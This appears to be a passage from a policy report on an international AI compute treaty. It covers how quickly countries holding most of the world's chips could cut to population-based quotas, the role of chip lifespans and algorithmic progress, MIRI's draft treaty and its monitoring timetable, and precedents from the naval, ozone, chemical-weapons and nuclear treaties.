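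GCI also considered weights that rise slowly and then steeply. With the setting it described as evenly balanced, the country would keep 53% after five years.

Another variant sets no limit on a country until its computing power per person approaches the world average. If the threshold were 95% of the average, Nigeria would face no limit until it had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, which it could not afford for years. Countries above the threshold would share the computing power left over by the others.

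### From 75% to 4%

A country with 75% of the world's compute and 4% of its population would be slightly more lopsided than the United States today. If the cap stays at 20 million H100-equivalents and the weight on population rises evenly over ten years, the country's share must fall by 7.1 percentage points a year, or 1.42 million H100-equivalents.

Some of the reduction happens anyway, because chips wear out. If a fifth of the country's chips wear out each year, that alone covers the cuts until about year six. In the first year, the country loses 15 points to wear but has to give up only 7.1, so it can buy new chips worth 7.9 points. This margin shrinks each year, because a fifth of a smaller stock is fewer chips.

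| Year | Quota at end of year (% of cap) | Lost to wear (points) | Change needed to meet the quota exactly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | 15.0 | buy 7.9 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 13.6 | buy 6.5 |
| 4 | 46.6 | 10.7 | buy 3.6 |
| 6 | 32.4 | 7.9 | buy 0.8 |
| 7 | 25.3 | 6.5 | shed 0.6 |
| 8 | 18.2 | 5.1 | shed 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.2 | shed 4.9 |

The country would have to shed 2.2 million working H100-equivalents over the last four years, after buying more than twice that many in the first six. It could avoid most of this waste by buying less at the start. If it never replaced a worn-out chip, it would stay within its quota for nine years and end the tenth with 8% instead of 4%. With 20% of its chips retiring each year and none replaced, it would reach 4% in about 13 years.

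Growth in the cap would reduce the country's share much faster. If the country froze its holdings at 15 million while the world total doubled every nine months, its share would fall to 4% in a little over three years, and the country could still replace every chip that wore out. Epoch AI reports a nine-month doubling time for new chips per quarter, but the total stock has recently grown at almost the same rate.

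This version is fast because it hardly limits AI. The world would end up with 375 million H100-equivalents, nearly 19 times as many as at the start. All the growth would have to come from countries that began with 5 million between them, and their combined holdings would have to grow fivefold within nine months. If those holdings only doubled every nine months, the fall to 4% would take about 4.6 years.

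For a country that buys no chips, the time needed is:

years = ln(present share ÷ target share) ÷ [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 − d)]

Here g is the cap's yearly growth and d is the fraction of chips that wears out each year. The table gives the number of years it takes to fall from 75% to 4%.

| Chips wearing out each year | Cap shrinks 10% a year | Cap stays constant | Cap grows 25% a year | Cap doubles every nine months |
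|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | never | 31 | 9 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 25 | 13 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 12 | 8 | 5 | 2.3 |

Owners must get rid of working chips if the treaty's convergence date comes sooner than the time in the table, but can keep buying some new ones if it comes later. A ten-year transition would therefore be easy if the cap grew 25% a year, but would force large holders to scrap a lot of hardware if the cap were shrinking. A strict cap would make equal shares harder to reach for governments that want both.

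### How long AI chips last

Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. Evidence on physical failure is limited because large AI data centres are so new.

The longest record of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, reports that these GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and derives a loss of roughly 30% a year. That rate is probably too high, because the 2.8-year average may mainly describe the units that failed. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, counts 4,220 failures among 19,319 GPUs, so about 78% had no recorded failure. However, more than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan, so operators did not watch most of them for the full seven years. GPUs at the top of a cabinet also failed sooner than those at the bottom.

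For newer chips, TrendForce reports an estimate based on Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faults in GPUs and their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days, which implies a failure rate of about 9% a year. Some of the faulty chips may have worked again after a restart or repair, so permanent losses could be lower.

Claims that chips have much shorter lives rest on weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware reported a figure of one to three years from an unnamed Alphabet specialist whose identity it could not confirm. But Goedecke, a software engineer, notes on a personal blog that Google has claimed to run eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. The head of Amazon's cloud business also said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia first shipped in 2020.

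Chips can stop being worth running long before they fail. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, explains that a data centre with limited power can earn several times as much by running newer chips on the same electricity. Tully's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (2026) reports an investment firm's view that the hardware may be worthless in as little as three years.

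Companies scrap old chips because they can get better ones. A country barred by a quota from buying replacements would repair more of its old chips and keep them running as long as they covered their electricity costs. The retirement rate under a strict cap might therefore be closer to the 9% in Meta's data than the 20% in the worked example. At 9%, a country that relied on wear alone would need about 31 years to complete its reduction.

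Another problem is that most of the chips would be new when the cap began, so few would wear out in its first years. If compute had been growing 2.6-fold a year until then, 62% of the chips would be less than a year old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, only about 1.4% would wear out in the first year of the cap and 62% in the fifth. On a ten-year linear path, the country with 75% would exceed its quota for the first three years even if it bought nothing, then lose most of its computing power within the next two years. Real failures would be more spread out, but a schedule that starts with small cuts and makes larger ones from about the fourth year would still fit a young stock better than a linear one.

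### Five ways to reduce holdings

| Route | Effect on the country's chips | How easily it could reverse the cut |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | They run until they fail | It would have to buy new chips |
| Transfer | Another country gets them | It would have to buy or rent chips |
| Conversion | They stay, but only run existing models | Within hours, if monitoring ended |
| Storage under seal | They sit unused in a warehouse | Within weeks or months |
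| Destruction | They are gone | It would have to buy new chips |

Not replacing chips is the cheapest way to reduce computing power, and inspectors could check it largely from sales records. But it is slow, and it denies users the benefit of better hardware.

Transfer would suit a treaty that aims for a fairer division. The seller recovers some money, the buyer fills its quota, and the world total stays the same. Used chips would also be quite valuable. For the five chip designs it studied from Nvidia's V100 onwards, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the American think tank IFP, found that three years after the launch of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied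 mainly on it. IFP expects future designs to spend less time at the frontier because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year.

The same evidence makes transfer risky if the treaty exists to limit dangerous AI. IFP estimates that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money. A ten-year transition that moved used chips abroad could therefore equip several new frontier developers in its first few years. Some chips might also go missing in transit. Fortune (2025) describes Chinese demand as "insatiable" and expects the black market to keep supplying it. Poorer countries would also find old chips harder to run, because the chips use more electricity for the same work and those countries often lack electricity.

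Conversion keeps existing services running. Under MIRI's draft treaty, owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, and governments would fit large data centres with seals and monitoring equipment. Conversion would not reduce a country's installed capacity, so it could satisfy a quota on training but not one on holdings. It is also the easiest route to reverse. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, their upper limit, in less than three hours.

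Storage takes slightly longer to reverse, since engineers would have to reinstall the chips, but the owner loses all the income from them. A government might prefer storage to destruction because it could use the chips again if the treaty collapsed. The stored chips would lose value quickly if others kept making better ones. If chip production had stopped worldwide, they would stay useful much longer, and rivals would have more reason to worry about them.

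Destroying chips gives rivals the most reassurance, but that reassurance is limited while factories keep making more. The country in the example would have to shed 14.2 million H100-equivalents, which the world produces in about seven months at the recent growth rate. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, but only if governments had decommissioned the chip supply chain along with the chips. The researchers chose not to propose this because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI.

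The draft would let governments pay owners to cooperate. A government could buy chips outright, subsidise electricity for owners who move them to a monitored site, or buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction. Destroying broken chips matters for any route that depends on chips wearing out, because a repair shop could otherwise return "retired" chips to use.

### Better algorithms and shrinking quotas

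A quota limits physical compute, but developers care about effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued through the ten-year example, the country's physical quota would fall by 95% while its effective compute rose about 3,000-fold. Effective compute would rise every year, even in the tenth, when better algorithms would slightly more than offset a 64% cut in the quota.

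To hold the world's effective compute at today's level, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. A cap of 20 million H100-equivalents would shrink to 740,000 after three years and to about 340 after ten. Long before then, ordinary computers could train models that need a large data centre today. Scher and colleagues regard monitoring such computers as undesirable even if it were possible, which is one reason they would restrict AI research as well as compute.

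Algorithmic progress is also uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. No schedule drawn up in advance could allow for a jump like that. Under their draft, a technical body would test models trained within the limits and could tighten the thresholds unless the governing council objected. A quota treaty would need a similar power, because in the three years between reviews the compute needed would fall roughly 27-fold.

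A cap might slow the algorithms too, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, tested this by looking at what past discoveries had required. The study worked as follows:

1. Barnett listed 36 improvements to pretraining, the main stage of training, that developers used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors.
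2. For each improvement, Barnett estimated from the original paper the total FLOP of the experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.
3. Barnett then counted how many of the 36 would have fitted under various caps on either quantity.

About half of the 36 improvements would have fitted even under very strict caps, such as the total FLOP used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, or hardware equal to eight H100s. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in roughly eleven hours at half its peak 8-bit rate. Nine of the improvements needed hardly any FLOP because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be developed without full training runs. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s by Barnett's conversion.

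Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This conclusion applies even more strongly to national quotas. If past trends continue, the median algorithmic improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. The country in the example would still have 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of its transition, and Costa Rica would have 12,500 under equal shares per person. Only limits on individual laboratories could be nearly as strict as the caps Barnett tested.

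The study understates how much compute researchers used because it counts their published experiments but leaves out their failures. It also omits most of the later work that checks whether an idea still helps in a very large model, and everything inside closed companies such as OpenAI. But it may overstate how much compute researchers need, since those with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner. The count of 36 gives every improvement equal weight, so "half of the improvements" does not mean half of the progress. The FLOP required per improvement is also rising about 2.5-fold a year, so a given cap would hinder research more in 2028 than it would have in 2020.

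### The case for a short transition

Besides the progress of algorithms, the main argument for speed is what incumbents could do with their extra computing power during the transition. On a linear path with a cap of 20 million, each extra year of transition gives the country in the example 7.1 million H100-equivalent years beyond its final quota. With chips running at half of peak speed, that is enough for more than 200 training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Over a ten-year transition, the country would use about as much computing power as its final quota would allow in a century.

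The incumbent would also keep the models, money and experience it gained during the transition. Other countries might expect equality at the end, but by then the incumbent might have built a lead that no longer depended on having more chips. A training threshold that applied from the first day would reduce this advantage, though the incumbent could still run more copies of its models and do more small experiments.

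A long transition also gives companies more time to lobby for a longer one, as the EU's repeated extensions of free carbon permits suggest. The country in the ten-year example would not have to give up working chips until year seven, so the government that signed the treaty could leave much of the burden to its successors.

### The case for a long transition

Owners want time to recover what they spent. According to SiliconANGLE, by 2023 the three largest cloud companies had switched from depreciating their servers over three or four years to depreciating them over six, though theCUBE Research corrects Amazon's figure to five. Because the stock of chips has been growing 2.6-fold a year, the average chip is only about one year old, so an immediate cut would affect hardware with roughly 80% of its cost still on the books.

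This argument supports a reduction over five or six years, not ten or twenty, and only three if the investors who expect chips to be worthless after three years are right. Power lines and buildings last longer, but their owners could use them for other kinds of computing. A five-year path would still waste more hardware. With a constant cap and 20% yearly wear, the country in the example would have to shed about 5 million working H100-equivalents over five years, compared with 2.2 million over ten. Compensation could make the shorter path fairer without giving incumbents another five years of extra compute.

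Customers need time too. Hospitals, software companies and governments increasingly rely on AI services, and Epoch AI thought that a compute shortage was probably near even without a quota, particularly for agents working through long documents. A sudden cut would raise prices and might push out the customers least able to pay. But Epoch AI also expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones quickly. The compute needed to maintain today's services should therefore fall each year as algorithms improve, which makes a fast transition easier for users but a slow one more dangerous.

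Inspectors also need time, because no government will make deep cuts unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. Scher and colleagues note that tools for tracking chips remotely are at an early stage and that owners could refuse software updates. Until better tools exist, inspectors would need regular physical access. This is a good reason to delay the deepest cuts, but monitoring could begin immediately at the largest sites.

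The arguments for delay mostly concern owning chips and serving customers, so they give little reason to let incumbents continue their largest training runs during the transition. A treaty could restrict those runs immediately, reduce total holdings over about five years, and compensate owners who had to give up working hardware.

### MIRI's staged plan

MIRI's draft shows what an orderly start might look like, though its purpose is to stop dangerous training and not to equalise holdings. Scher and colleagues describe six stages as one possible path, and say they are not recommending it:

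1. The American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. The two countries exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacity of data centres, and notify each other before very large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits on training and research, and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
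4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on the safety of superintelligence and on its social and political effects.
6. They build superintelligence with the safeguards they have developed.

None of these stages has a date. The deadlines are in a separate timetable for finding chips once the agreement takes effect. That timetable starts with the largest clusters because they could break the limits soonest and are the easiest to find.

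| Clusters above this size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for monitoring | Time a cluster of this size needs for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Most chips would come under monitoring almost immediately, because a few sites hold most of them. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually keep operating where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move them to secure facilities, with international inspectors accompanying all major transfers. The first deadline is realistic only if governments prepare beforehand. Scher and colleagues want them to already be tracking every cluster above 1,000 and have secure buildings and trained staff ready.

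The deadlines closely match the time the smallest cluster in each group would need to reach the upper limit, so larger clusters in the same group could finish much sooner. A cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents could avoid the first deadline and complete a prohibited run in about 31 hours, more than eight days before inspectors had to find it. Setting deadlines by the largest cluster in each group would close this gap, but the authorities would then have about a day to find every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents.

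Better algorithms would also weaken the protection gained by meeting the last deadline. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after two years a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents could train a model that would have needed 144 at the start. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this. If they failed, governments would have to lower the 16-chip threshold just as they finished enforcing it.

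## How earlier treaties treated large holders

Large holders have agreed to deep cuts in earlier treaties. In 1922 the strongest navies agreed to scrap battleships, in 1987 the main users of ozone-destroying chemicals agreed to reduce them, and in 1993 the owners of chemical weapons promised to destroy them all. The nuclear powers gave up much less in 1968, when they promised only to negotiate. None of the four treaties based final shares on population, but the ozone treaty used consumption per person to decide which countries could wait.

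### Battleships: the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive new capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then determined a navy's strength. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them unfinished. In February 1922 the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that named every capital ship each country could keep (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

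| Country | Ships kept | Tonnage kept | Final quota | Further change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,850 | 525,000 | almost none |
| Britain | 20 | 558,950 | 525,000 | −6% |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | +5% |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 177,800 (metric) | −20% |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 177,800 (metric) | −3% |

The American and British figures include two new ships that each country could finish in exchange for older ones. The quotas are in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Historians usually give the last two numbers as 1.75 because they round the American quota down to 500,000 tons.

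These shares roughly followed the strength of the fleets in 1921, so the treaty was a form of grandfathering. Most of the sacrifice came at the start. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, navies had to make the surplus ships useless for war by removing their guns, ammunition, radios and either their engines or their side armour. They had another year to sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets. A compute treaty could copy this sequence by requiring owners to remove the fast connections between chips within weeks, which would stop large training runs, and giving them longer to sell or destroy the chips.

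With a few listed exceptions, no country could start building a capital ship until November 1931. After that, countries could replace ships that were at least 20 years old. The treaty also limited each new ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It therefore combined a limit on individual ships, which resembles a training threshold, with a quota for each country.

Japan had wanted tonnage equal to 70% of America's and got 60%. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that the deal would also shrink the American fleet, making it less of a threat. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Chinese negotiators could apply Katō's reasoning to a freeze on compute. The United States is now about 12 million H100-equivalents ahead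 of China. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in another year, with 78% of the new chips going to the United States and 10% to China, the American lead would reach about 34 million.

The treaty held down the number of battleships but shifted competition to cruisers, which it limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each without setting national totals. A conference in 1927 failed to stop the race to build them. In 1930 the three largest naval powers agreed on cruiser limits in London, and under the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* they also disposed of more capital ships and extended the building pause through 1936. Aircraft carriers did have national quotas, but each country could convert two hulls into carriers that it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States and Japan both did so, and carriers became the decisive ships of the Pacific war.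 A quota in H100-equivalents could similarly push competition into memory bandwidth, which that unit doesn't measure, or into better algorithms.

Any of the five countries could end the treaty for all of them with two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the battleship limits ended at the end of 1936, after a little over 13 years. Japan also walked out of a last conference in January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders did not sound the alarm because they were convinced they could win an arms race.

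### Ozone: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol at first covered eight chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Each industrial country had to cut its CFC production and consumption to half of its own 1986 levels by the late 1990s. Later meetings tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996.

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also made an exception for factories under construction. A country could add the output of some of these factories to its 1986 baseline if it completed them by the end of 1990 and its consumption stayed below 0.5 kilograms per person. This mainly helped the Soviet Union. Owners of half-built data centres would surely ask for the same treatment, and a per-person limit would stop the countries with the most compute from using the exception to enlarge their baselines.

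Developing countries got more time. UNEP's *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme, gives the original rule:

1. A developing country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person when it joined, or at any time in the next ten years.
2. It could delay its cuts by ten years, but could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person in the meantime.
3. Its later cuts started from its average consumption in 1995–97 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

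This is the closest precedent for using population in a compute treaty, but it gave poor countries much less than an equal share. Americans consumed more than a kilogram each in 1986, so even after the halving they would still have been well above the ceiling for poor countries. The ceiling also did not reserve unused allowance for countries below it, so a country that consumed only 0.1 kilograms per person in 1995–97 had to make its later cuts from that level.

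Suppose a compute treaty copied the rule and set the ceiling at the world average of one H100-equivalent per 415 people. Nigeria could grow to about 580,000 H100-equivalents over ten years. But China also has less compute per person than the world average, and it counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol. It could therefore add 1.4 million while the United States was cutting, which no American government would accept. A ceiling at a quarter of the average would exclude China and still let Nigeria grow to 145,000.

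Setting a baseline on future years gives countries a reason to consume more before those years end. The per-person ceiling limited this for CFCs. The protocol now also covers HFCs, which replaced the earlier chemicals but strongly warm the climate, and its HFC baselines are looser. Under the amended text that UNEP publishes, most developing countries start from their average HFC use in 2020–22 and must cut to 20% of the baseline by 2045. A second group starts from 2024–26 and has until 2047 to reach 15%. Both groups may also add to their HFC baseline 65% of their baseline for an older group of chemicals. Governments agreed on these dates in 2016, before either baseline period began. Compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, so even two years' warning would let a country increase its baseline almost sevenfold.

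The protocol came with money and with limits on trade. Since 1991 rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into a Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra costs that developing countries face in switching to other chemicals. Under the amended Article 5, those countries' ability to comply depends on this help. If the money or technology does not arrive, a government can report that it cannot meet its targets, and the members must meet to discuss the problem before starting non-compliance procedures against it. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) controls trade with countries outside the treaty. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from those countries, and later to stop selling to them, unless those countries could show they were following the rules.

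Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Chemical weapons: everyone goes to zero

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Countries that owned chemical weapons had to declare their stockpiles, admit inspectors and destroy all their weapons within ten years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the system, and its *A. Declarations* sets deadlines for destroying the most dangerous weapons: 1% by the third year, 20% by the fifth, 45% by the seventh and all of them by the tenth. Members could extend the last deadline, but not beyond the fifteenth year.

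This schedule was based on what the text calls "the principle of levelling out". Every country had to destroy the same percentage at each step, so the larger stockpiles lost more tonnes. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, so Russia's lead would have fallen from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600 once both had destroyed 45%, without either country having to disarm before the other.

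*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2014) gives the declared stockpiles and extended deadlines. The completion dates for the two largest holders come from OPCW (2017) and OPCW (2023).

| Country | Declared stockpile (tonnes) | Final deadline | Completed | Delay after final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | July 2007 | up to 3 months |
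| South Korea | about 2,000 (estimate) | December 2008 | July 2008 | none |
| India | about 2,000 (estimate) | April 2009 | March 2009 | none |
| Russia | about 40,000 | April 2012 | September 2017 | 5 years 5 months |
| United States | about 28,000 | April 2012 | July 2023 | 11 years 2 months |

The Chemical Weapons Convention required countries to destroy their stockpiles within ten years, but Russia took 20 and the United States 26. The United States had destroyed 90% of its stockpile by the end of 2011 but needed more than eleven years for the rest. The last weapons were in Colorado and Kentucky, where residents had opposed incinerators and the army had to build plants that used other methods. Albania told the OPCW two days before its deadline that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out.

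Russia and the United States suffered no penalty for missing the final deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. In December 2011, when both were about to miss it, the members adopted OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). It told them, along with Libya, to finish "in the shortest time possible" and let each set its own completion date. In return, they had to report their progress at every regular meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council and invite delegations to see the work. The decision described the delay as unrelated to their commitment to disarm. Asada reports that Iran objected because it wanted the members to declare a breach, notify the UN and set a strict time limit.

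OPCW's *Article IV* makes each owner pay for destroying its own weapons and, normally, for the inspections. Russia still got help with the cost. In 2002 the G8 countries promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a programme that included destroying chemical weapons. The United States set itself a final target date of 30 September 2023 for destroying its stockpile and, according to the US defence department, finished almost three months early.

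By then inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared. Chemical weapons had not been eliminated entirely, since four countries remained outside the convention and the OPCW was still dealing with recent uses.

### Nuclear weapons: a cut-off date and no deadline

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China had tested its first bomb just over two years before the cut-off. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, and could have joined the treaty only by giving up nuclear weapons.

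Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology. Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline, no limit on warheads and no penalty for the five.

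The treaty probably did more to stop new nuclear powers from emerging than to disarm the existing ones. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but mostly because of separate deals between Washington and Moscow and cuts each made on its own.

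The missing date remains a grievance almost six decades later. *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026) repeats the complaint, and *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing divisions over disarmament. But the immediate reason the 2026 review conference failed was a deadlock over Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026), which reports that the two conferences before it also broke down over a single regional issue.

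A compute treaty with a cut-off like the NPT's might recognise the United States and China as "compute powers" and ask them to negotiate reductions later. Both would find it easy to sign, but countries without much compute could cite the NPT's record as a reason to demand deadlines for those reductions.

### The four treaties compared

| | Washington, 1922 | Montreal, 1987 | Chemical weapons, 1993 | NPT, 1968 |
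|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fleets of November 1921, including unfinished ships | 1986 for rich countries; mainly 1995–97 for poor ones | Each country's declared stockpile | Nuclear test before 1967 |
| Final shares | Fixed and unequal | Zero for CFCs; small remainders for HFCs | Zero | Five recognised holders; no final number |
| Time allowed | 18 months for scrapping, then slow replacement | About a decade for rich countries; ten years more for poor ones | Ten years, extendable to 15 | No limit |
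| Help | Freeze on Pacific bases | Fund and technology for poor countries | Foreign aid for Russia | Civilian nuclear technology for countries without weapons |
| Penalties for large holders | None | Trade limits if they stayed outside | None in practice | None |
| Result | Fewer battleships; collapse after 1936 | About 99% phased out | All declared stocks gone, 11 years after the final deadline | Few new nuclear states; large arsenals remain |

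### What helped the treaties succeed

The two most successful treaties, on ozone and chemical weapons, mostly avoided the problem of permanent shares because every country had to reach zero eventually. Timetables could differ without any country accepting a permanently lower rank. Only the Washington treaty gave each large holder a lasting, unequal limit, as most compute quotas would, and Japan resented its limit enough to leave. Nobody proposes reducing the world's compute to zero, but a treaty could ban training runs above some size for every country. The experience with CFCs and chemical weapons is more relevant to such a ban than to dividing up chips.

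Holders also gave up things they had come to value less. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. According to a US Navy history of the Washington conference, governments faced public hostility to military spending and hoped to win votes by cutting it. American technology companies, by contrast, are still buying huge numbers of chips, so their government would be asking them to give up something they want more of.

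Deadlines seem to have helped even when countries missed them. Russia and the United States had to explain their delays to other governments several times a year, and both eventually finished. The nuclear powers have no deadline for disarming. Deadlines may not explain the whole difference, though, because governments agree to them mainly for weapons they are already willing to give up.

The Montreal Protocol was also much easier to update than the Washington treaty. Its members can tighten the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers by a two-thirds majority vote, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. The Washington treaty provided for only one conference on technical developments, eight years after it took effect. Waiting that long would be far too slow for AI, given how quickly algorithms improve.

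Penalties do little to explain why large holders complied in these cases. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits gave countries a strong reason to join, but no comparable threat led Russia and the United States to destroy their chemical weapons.

### Where chips are different

Chemical weapons sat in storage, so destroying them interrupted nobody's work, whereas chips serve customers every hour of the day. Missing a deadline also matters more with chips. A shell that stays under seal for an extra eleven years gives its owner little, but a data centre that stays open that long can keep training new models. The OPCW's members were patient with missed deadlines, but the same patience with chips would be a serious mistake unless the largest training runs had already stopped.

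CFCs are a closer parallel to compute because people used them daily and private companies made them. But a refrigerator works equally well with another gas, while the nearest substitute for compute is a better algorithm, which would preserve both the service and the danger. A fund for buying substitutes would therefore have to pay for something else, such as access to models that stay under their developers' control.

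Ownership also makes the Washington Naval Treaty a weaker precedent. The governments that signed it owned their navies and could order battleships scrapped, whereas a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The US government would have to buy their surplus chips or revoke permission to run them, and could expect lawsuits either way. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can regulate private producers under a treaty, but those producers had new products to sell to the same customers.

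Chips also age much faster than ships. A ten-year building pause was half the life of a battleship, but it would outlast most AI chips. If a compute treaty took eighteen months to go from signature to entry into force, as the Washington treaty did, the world's compute would by then be about four times as large as when the negotiators divided it, unless a freeze applied from the day of signing.

The parties are also further apart now than they were in 1922. The United States then accepted equality with Britain and a lead over Japan of less than two to one. Its lead over China in compute is about seven to one. The five naval powers had just won a war on the same side (1914-1918-online, *Washington Conference 1921-1922*, 2021), whereas the United States and China are rivals with no recent alliance.

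### Why four cases cannot establish a rule

These four treaties differ in too many ways to show which feature determined their outcomes. Just six yes-or-no features, such as whether a treaty had a deadline, a fund or inspectors, can combine in 64 ways. The ozone treaty had substitute chemicals, funding, trade limits and easy amendment, so its success cannot show how it would have fared with only two of them.

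The selection is also biased towards agreements that governments signed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and this dispute over a large holder's transition period ended without a treaty. The record would also look less encouraging for countries that want large transfers if it included emission permits and satellite positions, where existing users kept much of what they had.

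A treaty's success may depend less on its design than on circumstances that no treaty can reproduce. Costlow, an analyst at an American defence think tank, attributes the Washington agreement to several factors coinciding and sees parallels between 1922 and 2022, including a rising power in Asia and an America tired of war. He notes that the prospects for arms control looked poor in 1922 too. One case from a century ago is almost no evidence about the odds of a compute treaty, though it might encourage people who want one.

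The destruction of the declared chemical weapons is only one case, but it disproves the claim that great powers never give up an entire class of weapons. It also shows that they can miss a treaty deadline, so any plan that relies on a ten-year deadline should specify what happens to the chips that remain in year eleven.

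## Compliance and enforcement while holdings are unequal

A quota treaty would be hardest to enforce in its early years, and a large holder would gain more and risk less by breaking the rules in year one than in year nine. The United States would begin with about 14 million H100-equivalents, enough in principle to complete a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in about eight days at half of peak speed. Countries with few chips would not yet have made any concessions that they could withdraw in response to a breach. Inspectors would still be building their registries and waiting for some of their equipment.

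Distrust would make this worse. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours international arms control on AI partly because it intends to gain an advantage by cheating. Whether or not they are right, American senators who agree with them would not ratify a treaty that relied on Chinese declarations.

### Declaring a baseline

Under grandfathering or gradual convergence, countries can increase their quotas by buying chips before a baseline date that is announced in advance. Suppose two countries hold 1 million H100-equivalents each and agree to share a cap of 2 million in proportion to their baselines. If one buys another million before the date, its quota rises to 1.33 million and the other's falls to 0.67 million. If both buy another million, their quotas stay at 1 million each and both have wasted their money.

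The table compares four rules for a country that has 1 million H100-equivalents today. Its stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, so the country would normally have 2.6 million in a year, but it could reach 4 million by buying extra.

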